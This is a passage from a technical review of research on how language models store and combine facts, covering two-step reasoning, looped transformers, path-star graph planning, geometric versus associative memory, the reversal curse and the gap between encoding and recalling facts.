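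The Wikidata test is still far from ordinary text. The researchers chose a densely connected set of facts to get 7.2 two-step training questions per practised fact. They cite earlier work that found a ratio of about 0.5 in a standard set of questions based on Wikipedia, which is too low to produce even the late improvement on practised facts.

Looping alone was also not enough. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two separate worlds with the same relations, each containing 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The training data included every single fact from both worlds, but two-step questions about only the first. After 3,000 passes over the data, a looped transformer correctly answered 71.1% of new two-step questions about the first world and 8.3% of those about the second.

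In both worlds, the model had found the bridge entity by the end of the first loop, when the logit lens gave the correct entity a probability of almost 1. But the vector for that entity had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the entity's input vector, which the block receives when the name appears in the text. The second loop therefore had to look up Lennon from a vector unlike the one it had learned to use.

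Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without retraining. Between the two loops, they replaced the bridge vector *h* with a mixture,

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,e,$$

where *e* is the normalised input vector of the token that the model considered most likely. With α at 0.1, accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, accuracy in both worlds approached 100%. The facts and the layers were the same before and after the change, so the form of the bridge vector had caused most of the failures. Their new architecture, DiscoLoop, learns to add such a vector during training and reached nearly perfect accuracy in both worlds.

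The starting score was much lower than in Kohli's experiment, for at least two possible reasons. Kohli's unpractised facts concerned entities that also appeared in practised facts, whereas no entity in Fu's second world was ever a bridge in training. Fu's training data also had only 2 two-step questions per practised fact, compared with 7.2 in Kohli's.

These results suggest why Balesni's attempt to put facts in the right layers failed. The upper layers of Llama-3 may have learned to retrieve Hay's birthplace from the vector they received when her name was in the text. In the two-step question, the lower layers may have supplied a different vector for her, which would have kept the upper layers from retrieving the birthplace even though it was stored there. Wang and Sun's explanation of the reversal curse involves a similar mismatch between how the model represents an entity when reading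 it and when predicting it.

Looping deals with the layer where a fact is stored, but not the direction in which the model learned it. If a model has learned only that John Lennon sang "Imagine", with his name first, getting from the song to Lennon is a reverse query. Another pass through the same weights shouldn't help, because they link Lennon to the song but not the song to Lennon.

### Practice with the rule and practice with the facts

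The small models discussed so far mostly learned from strings of symbols. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic biographies of 100,000 people, based on those of Allen-Zhu and Li. Each person had a friend and an enemy, so the model could be asked when someone's friend was born. Everyone had five reworded and shuffled biographies, but only one group, the exposed people, also appeared in two-step statements during pretraining. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so people in the held-out group never served as the bridge, or middle person, in those statements.

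The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about 75% of the exposed people and tested them on the rest and on the held-out group. They compared nine kinds of additional pretraining text, some in sentences and some in bare triples of subject, relation and object. The table shows five of them for a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights:

| Additional pretraining text | Exposed people, two steps | Held-out people, one step | Held-out people, two steps |
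|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Two-step sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Two-step sentences that leave it out | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Two-step triples that leave it out | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Two-step sentences and triples, both with and without the bridge | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Some of the failures on held-out people occurred because the model couldn't recall the single facts, especially in the fourth row, where it could recall only 40% of them. But this can't explain the result in general. A Llama-style model trained on the same kind of text recalled 99% of the single facts about held-out people and still answered only 1% of two-step questions about those people correctly.

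Text that named the bridge did not help on its own, probably because the model can predict the birth date from the friend's name when the name comes first, as it would in an ordinary biography. It therefore gets no practice at finding the friend internally. Leaving out the name removes this shortcut.

The scores for exposed people may overstate how well the models could reason. A pretraining sentence that gives the birth date of someone's friend without naming the friend already contains the answer to a two-step question. The test people appeared in the pretraining text, though not in the fine-tuning questions, so the models could have memorised some answers as single facts about the first person. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable rule. This fits the accuracy on three-step questions, which stayed at 1% or 2%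 even for exposed people.

The study's conclusion that exposure to two-step contexts is necessary for latent reasoning is too broad, because the looped models combined facts they had seen only singly. In the ordinary models, missing practice and the position of storage are compatible explanations, because practice is what leads training to put a copy of the fact in the upper layers. Kohli's comparison separates the two causes, because the looped and ordinary models had the same practice but only the looped models could use unpractised facts as a second step. Every successful looped model still had thousands of two-step questions about other facts from which to learn the procedure, so sharing layers removes the need to practise with each fact but not the need to learn how to combine facts.

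### Answers that appear before the bridge

It's less clear whether large pretrained models resolve a chain one layer at a time. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B and GPT-J on questions with two to four steps. They used Patchscopes, which inserts an activation from one prompt into another and uses the model's continuation to identify the entity the activation represents. If the models resolved the steps in layer order, the bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the answer.

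For two-step questions, the averages fitted that order. In Llama-3, the bridge first became readable at the subject's name around layer 4.6, and the answer at the end of the question around layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at 5.6. Among individual cases where both were readable, the answer came first in 37.2% of two-step, 46.0% of three-step and 69.8% of four-step questions. The researchers say they saw no inversion for two-step questions, which is true of the averages but not of all individual cases.

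The method can produce false positives in the lower layers, where its output is often noisy and may contain common names, such as countries, that happen to match the answer. After the researchers filtered out the least relevant 90% of outputs, the four-step gap in Llama-3 shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the filter. In GPT-J, the average layer for the final answer was never earlier than the average layer for the first bridge.

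The model may not use an early answer, so Liu and colleagues also disrupted activations and measured the effect on the correct answer's probability. In GPT-J, disrupting the lower layers at the end of the question lowered this probability more than disrupting them at the subject's name. The effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama-3, disrupting the end of the question had much less effect. They conclude that models sometimes recall a likely answer directly from the question's wording, and that weaker models rely on this more.

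A model could easily use such a shortcut for "Imagine". Texts about the song often mention Yoko Ono, so the model could connect the two without going through Lennon. Balesni and colleagues found that their models could answer two-step questions when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document. But a model trained on a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing could learn a direct link from Russ to Showing, so success in that case is weak evidence that the model looked up one fact and then the other.

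Relations can provide shortcuts too. Kohli and colleagues at first thought that their looped models, trained on chains of up to 40 steps, could follow chains of 80. When they disrupted activations in a 60-step example, they found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. In that dataset, several entities could lead to the same one by the same relation. Once two chains reach the same entity, they follow the same path as long as their remaining relations match, so after many steps the starting point hardly affects the answer.

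The researchers then redesigned the data so that each relation led from every entity to a different one. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 steps and could follow chains of up to 24 with more passes at test time. Too many passes made the answers worse.

Balesni and colleagues also found a case in pretrained models that a direct link can't easily explain. They taught a model an invented fact, for example that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, and then asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The model often answered correctly, although no training text could have connected Kevin with Python's creator. Zhang's standard transformer also succeeded when an unpractised first fact was followed by a practised second one. Pretraining probably includes many texts that mention Python's creator in different contexts, and some of them may have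 required the model to work out the language first. If so, the model could have learned a copy of the fact about Python's creator in its upper layers. Fine-tuning on reworded questions about Hay's birthplace may not have produced such a copy.

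## Finding a path through a memorised graph

A two-step question gives the model a starting point and the relations to follow. In a path-star graph, the model has to find the route itself. For example, the links 4–2, 2–6, 6–7, 4–3, 3–5 and 5–1 form two paths from the central node, 4. One runs through 2 and 6 to 7, and the other runs through 3 and 5 to 1. If the goal is 7, the model should write "4 2 6 7".

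The model only has to choose between 2 and 3 after the 4, which it can do by tracing back from 7 to 6 and then to 2.

### Why next-token training fails when the graph is in the prompt

Bachmann and Nagarajan gave models a list of links in random order, followed by the centre and the goal. For each experiment, they generated 200,000 graphs of the same shape but with different node numbers, so that a model had to learn a general procedure. They tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network that processes text without attention.

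Even after fitting the training examples perfectly, the models did no better on new graphs than choosing a path at random. With two paths they were right about half the time, and with five paths about a fifth of the time. More training didn't help, even though some models were trained for 500 passes over the data.

The cause is teacher-forcing, which shows the model the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one. Once the model can see "4 2", it can find 6 by looking for the link that starts with 2, and it can find 7 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut doesn't use the goal. Once the model has mastered it, the later tokens produce almost no error, so the model learns almost nothing more from them.

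That leaves the choice of 2, which the model now has to learn from its error on that token alone. Choosing correctly takes several lookups in a row, and a mistake in any of them usually makes the answer wrong. If a path requires five steps back and the model could try ten operations at each step, only one of the 100,000 combinations would work, and a combination with four correct operations would do no better than one with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the first choice grows exponentially with the length of the path.

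They tested this account by inserting a random first step into the answer, such as 3 when the goal was 7. On nearly all graphs, the models then followed the path from that step to its end almost every time, even when it led to the wrong node. The models had learned to continue a path but not to choose the first step that leads to the goal.

Two changes to the training helped. One was to make the model write the path backwards, as "7 6 2 4". Every step was then a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch could learn the task. The same networks could therefore perform the necessary steps if they wrote each one down. The other change replaced the correct answer in the model's input with dummy tokens, which made the shortcut impossible. The task was then usually too difficult for the models to learn, but they succeeded on some of the easier graphs. On the graph for which the researchers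 plotted training progress, the model learned the end of the path before the beginning, as expected if it was learning to trace back from the goal.

### Changing the objective

Kitouni and colleagues used the same puzzle, with two possible first steps, to compare training objectives. A model trained left to right scored 50%, which is chance. Adding a copy of each text reversed token by token didn't help (49%), probably because the reversed copy puts the answer before the graph, so the model has to write the path before it has read any of the links. A model trained with a random share of the tokens masked scored 100%.

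Random-rate masking can teach the steps that teacher-forcing leaves out. If training hides the 2 but leaves the 6 visible, the model can learn a single step back. If it hides both, the model has to get from 7 to 2 without seeing the 6. The easier examples may prepare the model for the harder ones. The varying rate may not be essential here, since a summary table in the paper also marks fixed-rate masking as successful on this puzzle, though it gives no accuracy figure.

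Kitouni and colleagues take the result as a sign that their training objective could improve planning as well as knowledge storage. The puzzle tests only planning, because the prompt contains the links and the model doesn't have to recall them from its weights. The result shows that the training objective affects planning, but it doesn't show that the form of stored knowledge affects it.

### The same puzzle with the graph in the weights

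In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) studied planning over stored links by making models memorise one large path-star graph. Some training examples gave a node and asked for one of its neighbours, and together these covered every link in both directions. Other examples gave only a goal and asked for the path to it from the centre, but these covered just 75% of the paths. For the remaining paths, the models had seen each link separately but never the whole path.

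The researchers trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes. In the best case, accuracy on the first step of unseen paths reached 100%. The largest graphs had 10,000 paths, so a random choice would be right once in 10,000 attempts. Mamba models also succeeded. Adding a few dummy tokens after the goal, which gave the model more computation before it had to answer, made learning faster.

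The models still succeeded when the researchers trained them only on the links and the first step of each path. They had therefore learned to choose the first step, which models with the graph in the prompt had failed to do, without any training on the later steps. When the researchers trained on whole paths, they saw no sign that the model learned the nodes from the goal backwards.

If the model found the first step by following stored links back from the goal, it should have faced the same exponential search. The training paths were also all the same length, so the model couldn't start with short ones and build up to longer ones. But this graph stayed fixed throughout training, whereas node numbers mean something different in every example when the graph is in the prompt. The model could therefore gradually change its representation of each node to reflect the node's place in the graph.

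### Two ways to store the links

Noroozizadeh and colleagues contrast two forms of storage. In associative memory, each node *u* has an arbitrary vector φ(*u*), and the links are in a matrix like the *W* that connected Cruise to Pfeiffer:

$$W = \sum_{(u,v)} \varphi(v)\,\varphi(u)^{\top}, \qquad \text{score}(v \mid u) = \varphi(v)^{\top} W\,\varphi(u).$$

The sum runs over the links in the training data. If the vectors have length one and are at right angles, *v* scores one when the model has learned a link from *u* to *v*, and zero otherwise. Given 7, the model can retrieve 6, but 2 and 3 both score zero. The model needs another lookup, from 6, to determine which of them leads to 7.

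In geometric memory, the arrangement of the vectors itself contains the links:

$$\text{score}(v \mid u) = \varphi_{\text{geo}}(u)^{\top}\varphi_{\text{geo}}(v).$$

Nodes that are close in the graph have similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in a training example. A small calculation shows how this can follow from the links alone. Give each node in the example a single number instead of a vector. Require the numbers to average zero and to have a fixed overall spread, then make the numbers of linked nodes as close as possible by minimising the sum of their squared differences. Up to scale and sign, the solution is:

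| Node | 7 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

No link joins 7 to either 2 or 3, but the product of the numbers for 7 and 2 is 0.42, while the product for 7 and 3 is −0.42. The model can therefore choose the first step by comparing the goal with the centre's two neighbours. It doesn't have to retrieve 6 first, so it also avoids having to fit a chain of lookups into a fixed order of layers. A graph with 10,000 paths needs vectors with many numbers, but the principle is the same.

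This matters for the reversal curse because the dot product of two vectors is the same in either order. If a model's scores came only from such products, and it used the same vector for a node when reading it and when predicting it, as the transformers in this study did, the score for 6 given 7 would equal the score for 7 given 6. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that the contrast between one-way and two-way storage may be a special case of that between associative and geometric memory.

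But a plain product can't distinguish between relations. It could place Cruise near Pfeiffer without recording which of them is the mother. This didn't matter for the graph, which had only one kind of link, but facts about people need something more, such as the separate matrix for each relation that Kim and colleagues fitted to their family models.

### Evidence that the models used an arrangement

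The researchers compared the vector for the goal of each path with the vectors for the first nodes of all the paths. A goal was generally closer to the first node of its own path than to the other first nodes, including on paths that the model had never had to write. The pattern also appeared in models they trained only on the separate links.

The researchers then fine-tuned a link-trained model on path-finding. It reached high accuracy on unseen paths, but its performance usually soon collapsed. They attribute the collapse to fine-tuning damaging the stored knowledge. The brief success suggests that learning the links had already produced much of the useful structure. The evidence from the vectors is more mixed. In another version of the paper, they averaged the distances between all the nodes on each path, and by this measure the transformer trained only on links showed no clustering by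 path. The Mamba model trained only on links had a much clearer pattern between goals and first nodes than the transformer did.

Similarity between neighbours alone would not solve the puzzle. Three nodes in a row could have the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each vector is similar to the next, but the first and third are at right angles, so comparing them would not reveal that a path connects their nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also checked similarities across whole graphs. In a ring of 15 nodes, the similarity between two nodes' vectors fell gradually as the nodes got further apart, so the vectors reflected longer distances too.

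To test whether path-finding depended on how the node vectors were arranged, the researchers froze them at their random starting values and trained the rest of the transformer. The model failed to learn the path-star task even after 50,000 passes over the data. This fits the idea that a model needs geometric memory to plan this way, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary. Freezing the vectors could hinder learning for other reasons, and a useful arrangement could in principle have formed in a later layer.

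### What determines the form of storage

It isn't obvious why a model should arrange its vectors like this when a table of links would fit the data equally well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues rule out several simple explanations:

- Training on paths isn't necessary, because models trained only on links developed an arrangement too.
- The models weren't too small for a table. On small graphs, they could memorise all the links with the node vectors frozen.
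- A table isn't harder to learn. In wide networks with frozen vectors, it took two training steps, while an arrangement took about 100 or more.
- A table doesn't need much more space. A path-star graph has one fewer link than it has nodes, so storing something for each link costs about as much as storing something for each node.

They found a partial answer in a much simpler model with node vectors but no layers in between. Its vectors settled into the same kind of pattern as the numbers in the table above, even when they were long enough to store the links in other ways. The researchers think that transformers have a similar tendency but mix it with associative storage, though they haven't proved this for deep networks.

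The form of storage also depended on the training settings. When a small network memorised a ring, small starting node vectors led to a geometric solution, while larger ones with a low learning rate led the network to store the ring as a table. With the larger starting vectors, a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay made the storage more geometric. We therefore can't tell which form of storage a model uses just from its ability to name each node's neighbours.

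In the example, 7's product with itself is 0.95 and its product with 6 is 0.76, so a model that relied only on closeness would wrongly answer "7" when asked for 7's neighbour. Networks partly correct for this by placing neighbours far apart along some directions, which makes the overall arrangement less regular. Training each node to predict itself, by adding a link from each node to itself, reduced this irregularity in the ring. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why identity sentences, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", help models with two-step questions. Ma and colleagues attributed the effect of such sentences on reverse queries to a preference for simple weight matrices, and the two explanations may be compatible.

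The researchers also interpret the late improvement that Wang, Yue and colleagues found on two-step questions as a shift from associative to geometric memory. Another explanation is that the upper layers gain a second copy of each fact. This explanation has more direct support in those experiments, because Zhang and colleagues improved accuracy by training the upper layers on the missing facts.

### Removing one direction

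The success on large graphs depended on training the links in both directions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this by removing one direction at a time, while still training the models on paths. In the example, outward links run from 4 to 2, 2 to 6 and 6 to 7, and inward links run the other way. The models had to write whole paths for goals that had not appeared in the path examples:

| Links in training | Path from centre to goal | Path from goal to centre |
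|---|---|---|
| Both directions | Succeeded | Succeeded, usually with higher accuracy |
| Outward only | Failed | Failed |
| Inward only | Failed | Succeeded, mainly on smaller graphs |

The failure with outward links connects one-way recall to planning more directly than the earlier experiments do. Choosing 2 as the first step towards 7 takes two reverse queries, or else an outward search along thousands of paths. The later steps follow the order the model learned, so the model is most likely to fail at the first step.

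Writing out the steps doesn't solve this problem. A model generating the path from goal to centre can write each node before looking for the next, but the model trained on outward links still failed. When the graph was in the prompt, writing the path backwards made the task easy because the model could use attention to follow each link from either end.

However, the missing reverse links may not be the only reason for the failure, because the model had also never used a goal as a starting point. The goals lie at the ends of the paths, so they have no outward links. For example, the model had learned to predict the test goal "7" after "6" but had never had to predict anything from "7". Giving each goal some unrelated outward links would test which of the two explains the failure.

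The result for inward links is harder to interpret. The model needs these links to trace back from 7 to 2, and on smaller graphs it could follow them when it wrote the path in that order. It may have failed to write the path from the centre because it couldn't make several lookups before answering. It may also have been able to choose 2 but not to continue from 2 to 6 and from 6 to 7, which again meant going against the order it had learned. The test counted only complete paths as correct. Scoring the first step separately would distinguish a failure to plan from a failure to write out the plan.

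On small graphs, the models did not need training in both directions, at least to arrange their vectors geometrically. A small transformer trained on only one direction of a ring's links still developed a geometric arrangement, and the researchers report similar results for their other small graphs. One possible reason is that the model used the same vector for a node as input and as output. Learning to predict 6 from 2 can then bring their vectors closer together, just as learning to predict 2 from 6 would.

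This exception means that one-way training data doesn't always produce purely one-way storage. It doesn't show that the models could answer reverse queries or find paths after one-way training, because the researchers examined only the vectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether the large models failed because the missing links had weakened the arrangement or because the models couldn't retrieve what they needed from it.

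### Paths that models could not join

An earlier study, *ALPINE* by Siwei Wang and colleagues (2024), had a less encouraging result. It examined whether transformers could learn reachability, meaning whether a series of links leads from one node to another. If one training path runs from A to B and another from B to C, then C is reachable from A, even if no single training path runs from A to C. The transformers failed to make this inference. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues' summary, the models memorised graphs of fewer than 500 nodes but could infer only paths, or parts of paths, that they had already seen.

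Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the models in *ALPINE* failed because they trained only on paths and never on separate links. The direction of the links could also have contributed, since a path from A to B trains a model to predict each node from those before it, but not to work back from B. The large path-star models failed without the reverse links, so adding separate links in only one direction might not have been enough to help the *ALPINE* models.

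The graphs also had different shapes. In a path-star graph, the model has to make only one choice, and all the nodes on a path can share a region of the vector space. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tried a harder graph in which every node after the centre, apart from the goals, had two branches, so the model had to choose at each step. Accuracy was above chance, but much lower when the test paths lay in parts of the graph that contained no training paths. The researchers say they don't know how well the results apply to other graphs, to large pretrained models, or to natural language, where names often have several tokens and texts express the same relation in many ways.

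### Planning in ordinary text

Language models can also plan in ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme in a couplet before reaching it, and Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 planned "accountant" before choosing "an". In both cases, altering the model's internal representation of the later word changed the words the model wrote before it. This is stronger evidence of planning than a correct answer or a successful probe.

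Neither study tested which direction the model had stored the relevant knowledge in. Claude had to find a word that rhymed with "grab it" and suited the line, and Qwen had to name a job from its description. Pretraining text probably contains rhyming words in both orders, and both sentences about accountants that begin with the job and ones that begin with the description. The models could therefore have retrieved both goal words through links learned in the required direction.

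The examples also need much less search than a path-star graph, because the model doesn't have to follow a series of stored links to find which early word leads to the goal. The finding that such planning improves with model size therefore doesn't show how well a larger model would find a path through facts it learned in only one order.

Researchers could adapt Hanna and Ameisen's task to test the connection. They could teach a model one group of invented job names using only sentences that put the name first, such as "An orvane is someone who repairs sails", and a second group using sentences that put the description first. They would then ask the model to continue prompts such as "Someone who repairs sails is", with half of the names needing "a" and half "an". If one-way recall limits this kind of planning, the model should choose the right article more often for the second group, and for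 the first group it should do no better than if it didn't know the job's name.

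## Telling a missing fact from a fact the model cannot recall

With invented job names, researchers would know exactly which sentences a model had learned from. They usually don't know this for facts from ordinary pretraining, so a wrong answer could mean that the model never learned the fact or that it learned it but couldn't retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these two cases by testing each fact in several ways. They conclude that the best models have stored nearly all the facts tested, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, not a missing association.

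### Encoding a fact and knowing it

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which the models have probably read. Each fact connects two entities. For example, three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band's page mentions the band before the bassist, so the forward query asks for the bassist and the reverse query asks for the band.

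The researchers counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it in either of two settings close to the original text. In the first, they gave the model everything on the page up to Paterson's name, typically about 100 words, and had it continue the sentence. In the second, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question.

A fact counts as known only if the model passes four questions without the surrounding text: a forward and a reverse query, each in two wordings. The model answered every question eight times, and it passed if

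$$\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}} > 0.5.$$

The researchers ran these questions with and without thinking, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. They always turned thinking off when they tested encoding, so that the model couldn't work out the missing word from other facts.

They tested 13 models. The table gives the percentage of facts in each category for six of them, leaving out the 1% or less that a model hadn't encoded but could answer with thinking:

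| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, recalled directly | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma3 27B | 23.1% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma3 1B | 85.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

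GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro 98%. But without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall about a third of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall about a quarter. The study appeared in early 2026, and the newest models it covered were GPT-5.2 and the Gemini-3 models, so these percentages may not hold for later systems. Newer releases didn't always do better, since GPT-5.2 encoded and recalled fewer facts than GPT-5.

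Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from how the two are defined. A model with a 93% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass at least one of two tests 99.5% of the time, but all of the other four only 75% of the time. Results for the same fact aren't independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but a model with no special difficulty in recall would still show some gap.

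The definitions can't account for all of it. GPT-5 passed both forward queries on only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. For the rest, it could produce the answer at the end of the Wikipedia passage but not in reply to a short question in the same order. Popularity also made a difference. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of these encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6% from the most visited pages but only 63.3% from the least visited.

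Encoding in this sense is only weak evidence that the weights contain the link a question needs. For example, the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on fixed-order biographies would have passed an encoding test for a person's employer, but they usually couldn't retrieve the employer from the name alone. Calderon and colleagues would count such a fact as encoded but not recalled, even though the weights lacked the link from the name to the employer.

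The encoding test is even less informative for reverse queries, because it only runs in the order of the text. The researchers made no reverse version, since the passage often contains the answer to the reverse question, frequently as the page title. The test therefore counts the fact as encoded if the model can get from a paragraph about Love and Money to Bobby Paterson, whether or not anything in its weights leads from Paterson to the band.

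### Reverse queries with the answer on display

GPT-5 passed the forward queries on 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse queries on 74%. All 13 models except Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse in reverse. The pattern also held when the researchers included facts that the models hadn't encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

A nine-point gap is much smaller than the gaps in experiments with invented facts, where models often got nearly everything right in one direction and nothing in the other. The most likely reason is that real facts often appear in both orders. "Forward" here refers to the order on a single Wikipedia page, and another text may well introduce Paterson first and then name his band. A model that stored the two directions separately would also show a small gap if it had read most facts in both orders.

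The reverse queries also contain extra clues, because each had to have only one right answer. More than one film could have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question asks which film "directed by Paola Cortellesi" did. A model could answer that from the director's name. The score of 74% therefore does not measure how often GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has read in only one order.

Calderon and colleagues base their main argument on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Each question had four options, and the wrong answers were of the same type as the right one. In this format, nine models did better on the reverse queries than on the forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers argue that if the models lacked a two-way association, reverse queries should be hard in any format. They conclude that the models have the association and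 fail only to recall it.

But multiple choice supplies the entity that the model was supposed to find. The one-way matrix from the earlier section on stored links is enough to produce their result. Let *a* stand for Love and Money and *b* for Bobby Paterson, and let the weights contain only the forward link, W = b aᵀ. In an open reverse query the model starts from *b*, and Wb is zero, so it has nothing to go on. In a multiple-choice question it also has the four bands, *a*₁ to *a*₄, and can compute

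$$\text{score}(a_i) = b^{\top} W a_i,$$

which is one for Love and Money and zero for the others. In words, the model looks up the bassist of each band and checks which one is Paterson. For a forward question with four bassists as options, the corresponding score is bᵢᵀWa, which for the correct pair is the same number. So a store that works in only one direction predicts a gap in recall and none in recognition, as Calderon and colleagues found.

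A transformer could plausibly do such a check. The lookups for the four bands are independent, so they can run in parallel in the same layers, and later layers can compare the results with the question. The small transformers that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained could compare entities using facts they had never practised comparing, though they couldn't chain such facts. A reverse question might even be easier in this format, because a model can rule out any band whose bassist it knows to be someone else.

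Equal multiple-choice scores are therefore no evidence for a link from Paterson to the band, though none of this shows that GPT-5 checks options this way.

### Recognition after training in one order

With invented facts, the order of training is known, so they allow a better test. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, some always introduced by name and some always by description. They then asked open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives the range of scores across the six models, which had between 7 and 13 billion parameters:

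| Order in training | Question | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name given, description wanted | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description given, name wanted | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name given, description wanted | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Description given, name wanted | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The scores for open questions measure how many of the right words appear in the answer, so an answer can score a few per cent just from words that many descriptions share.

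In the name-first group, the models almost never recalled the name but usually recognised it. This is a stronger version of the pattern in WikiProfile, because these models had never read the facts in the other order. Lin and colleagues interpret it much as Calderon and colleagues do, as a sign that the models understand that the name and the description refer to one person but are bad at recalling facts in reverse order.

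That view is hard to reconcile with the description-first group, where every model scored close to 25% on the multiple-choice test, the level of random guessing. If training had left an association that the model could use in either direction, the order of the training sentences shouldn't have mattered. It also shouldn't have mattered if the models simply picked the option that had appeared alongside the question's words in training.

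The simplest version of forward checking fails here too. Given a description, these models could produce the right name about nine times in ten. They could have passed the multiple-choice test by doing the same and picking the matching option, but their answers were no better than guesses.

Lin and colleagues explain this with what they call a thinking bias, a tendency for the models to start from the names when a question about a person contains them. Starting from a name leads to the matching description if the model was trained with names first, but to nothing useful if it was trained with descriptions first, because the lookup then runs against the order it learned. Lookup that starts from names and works only in the learned order fits all four multiple-choice results, whereas a two-way association fits only the name-first ones.

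To look for the bias directly, the researchers had four of the models write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. When the question gave a description and the names appeared only as options, the fine-tuned models still began 70.5% to 97.4% of these facts with a name. One model had learned that the composer of the first underwater symphony was Uriah Hawthorne. Although his name was among the options, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose Pendleton. The original chat models showed the same preference with real celebrities.

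This evidence is limited because English sentences about people tend to start with the name anyway, and the written fact may not reflect how the model reached its choice. Lin and colleagues therefore measured how sensitive the answer was to the model's attention to names and to descriptions. In the middle and upper layers, names mattered more, whether the question contained one name and several descriptions or the reverse. Such a score is a clue to what the model used, but not proof. A more direct test would be to disrupt the activations at the names of the options and see whether recognition failed.

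The habit of starting from names was hard to train away. The models were still at chance after twenty passes over the description-first facts instead of three. Practice with multiple-choice questions about other celebrities helped only with the celebrities in those questions. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 showed a similar pattern to the smaller models. Lin and colleagues say they haven't established the bias in closed models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3.

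### What thinking contributes

In GPT-5, thinking added 19 points on reverse queries and 12 on forward ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two. The gap also narrowed in eight of the other 12 models, but not in the Gemma3 models or Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself. They reject luck as the explanation for models trained to think, because thinking made those models answer correctly more consistently, as well as making them more likely to be right at least once.

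They favor retrieval over inference as the explanation for why thinking helps. With thinking, those models got right 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and no more than about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Each question also involves only one fact, so the model shouldn't need to deduce anything.

For reverse queries, a search through forward links would produce the same evidence. Asked which band Paterson formed with members of Friends Again, a model could list Scottish bands of the 1980s, recall the bassist of each, and stop when it reached Paterson. This is an inference, but it works only if the model has encoded the fact that the encoding test checks, in the same order as the test. Checking each candidate against the question would make the model's answers consistent. The right band must also come up as a candidate, which the extra clues in the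 question make more likely.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), a study of why thinking helps even with simple factual questions, offers some support for this. It notes that the models' written thoughts "tend to list candidate answers", recall related facts or describe a plan for searching, and rarely contain a chain of deductions. A forward search would need such a list of candidates. But the researchers didn't test whether the models checked the candidates, and they didn't sort their questions by the order in which a model would have read the facts.

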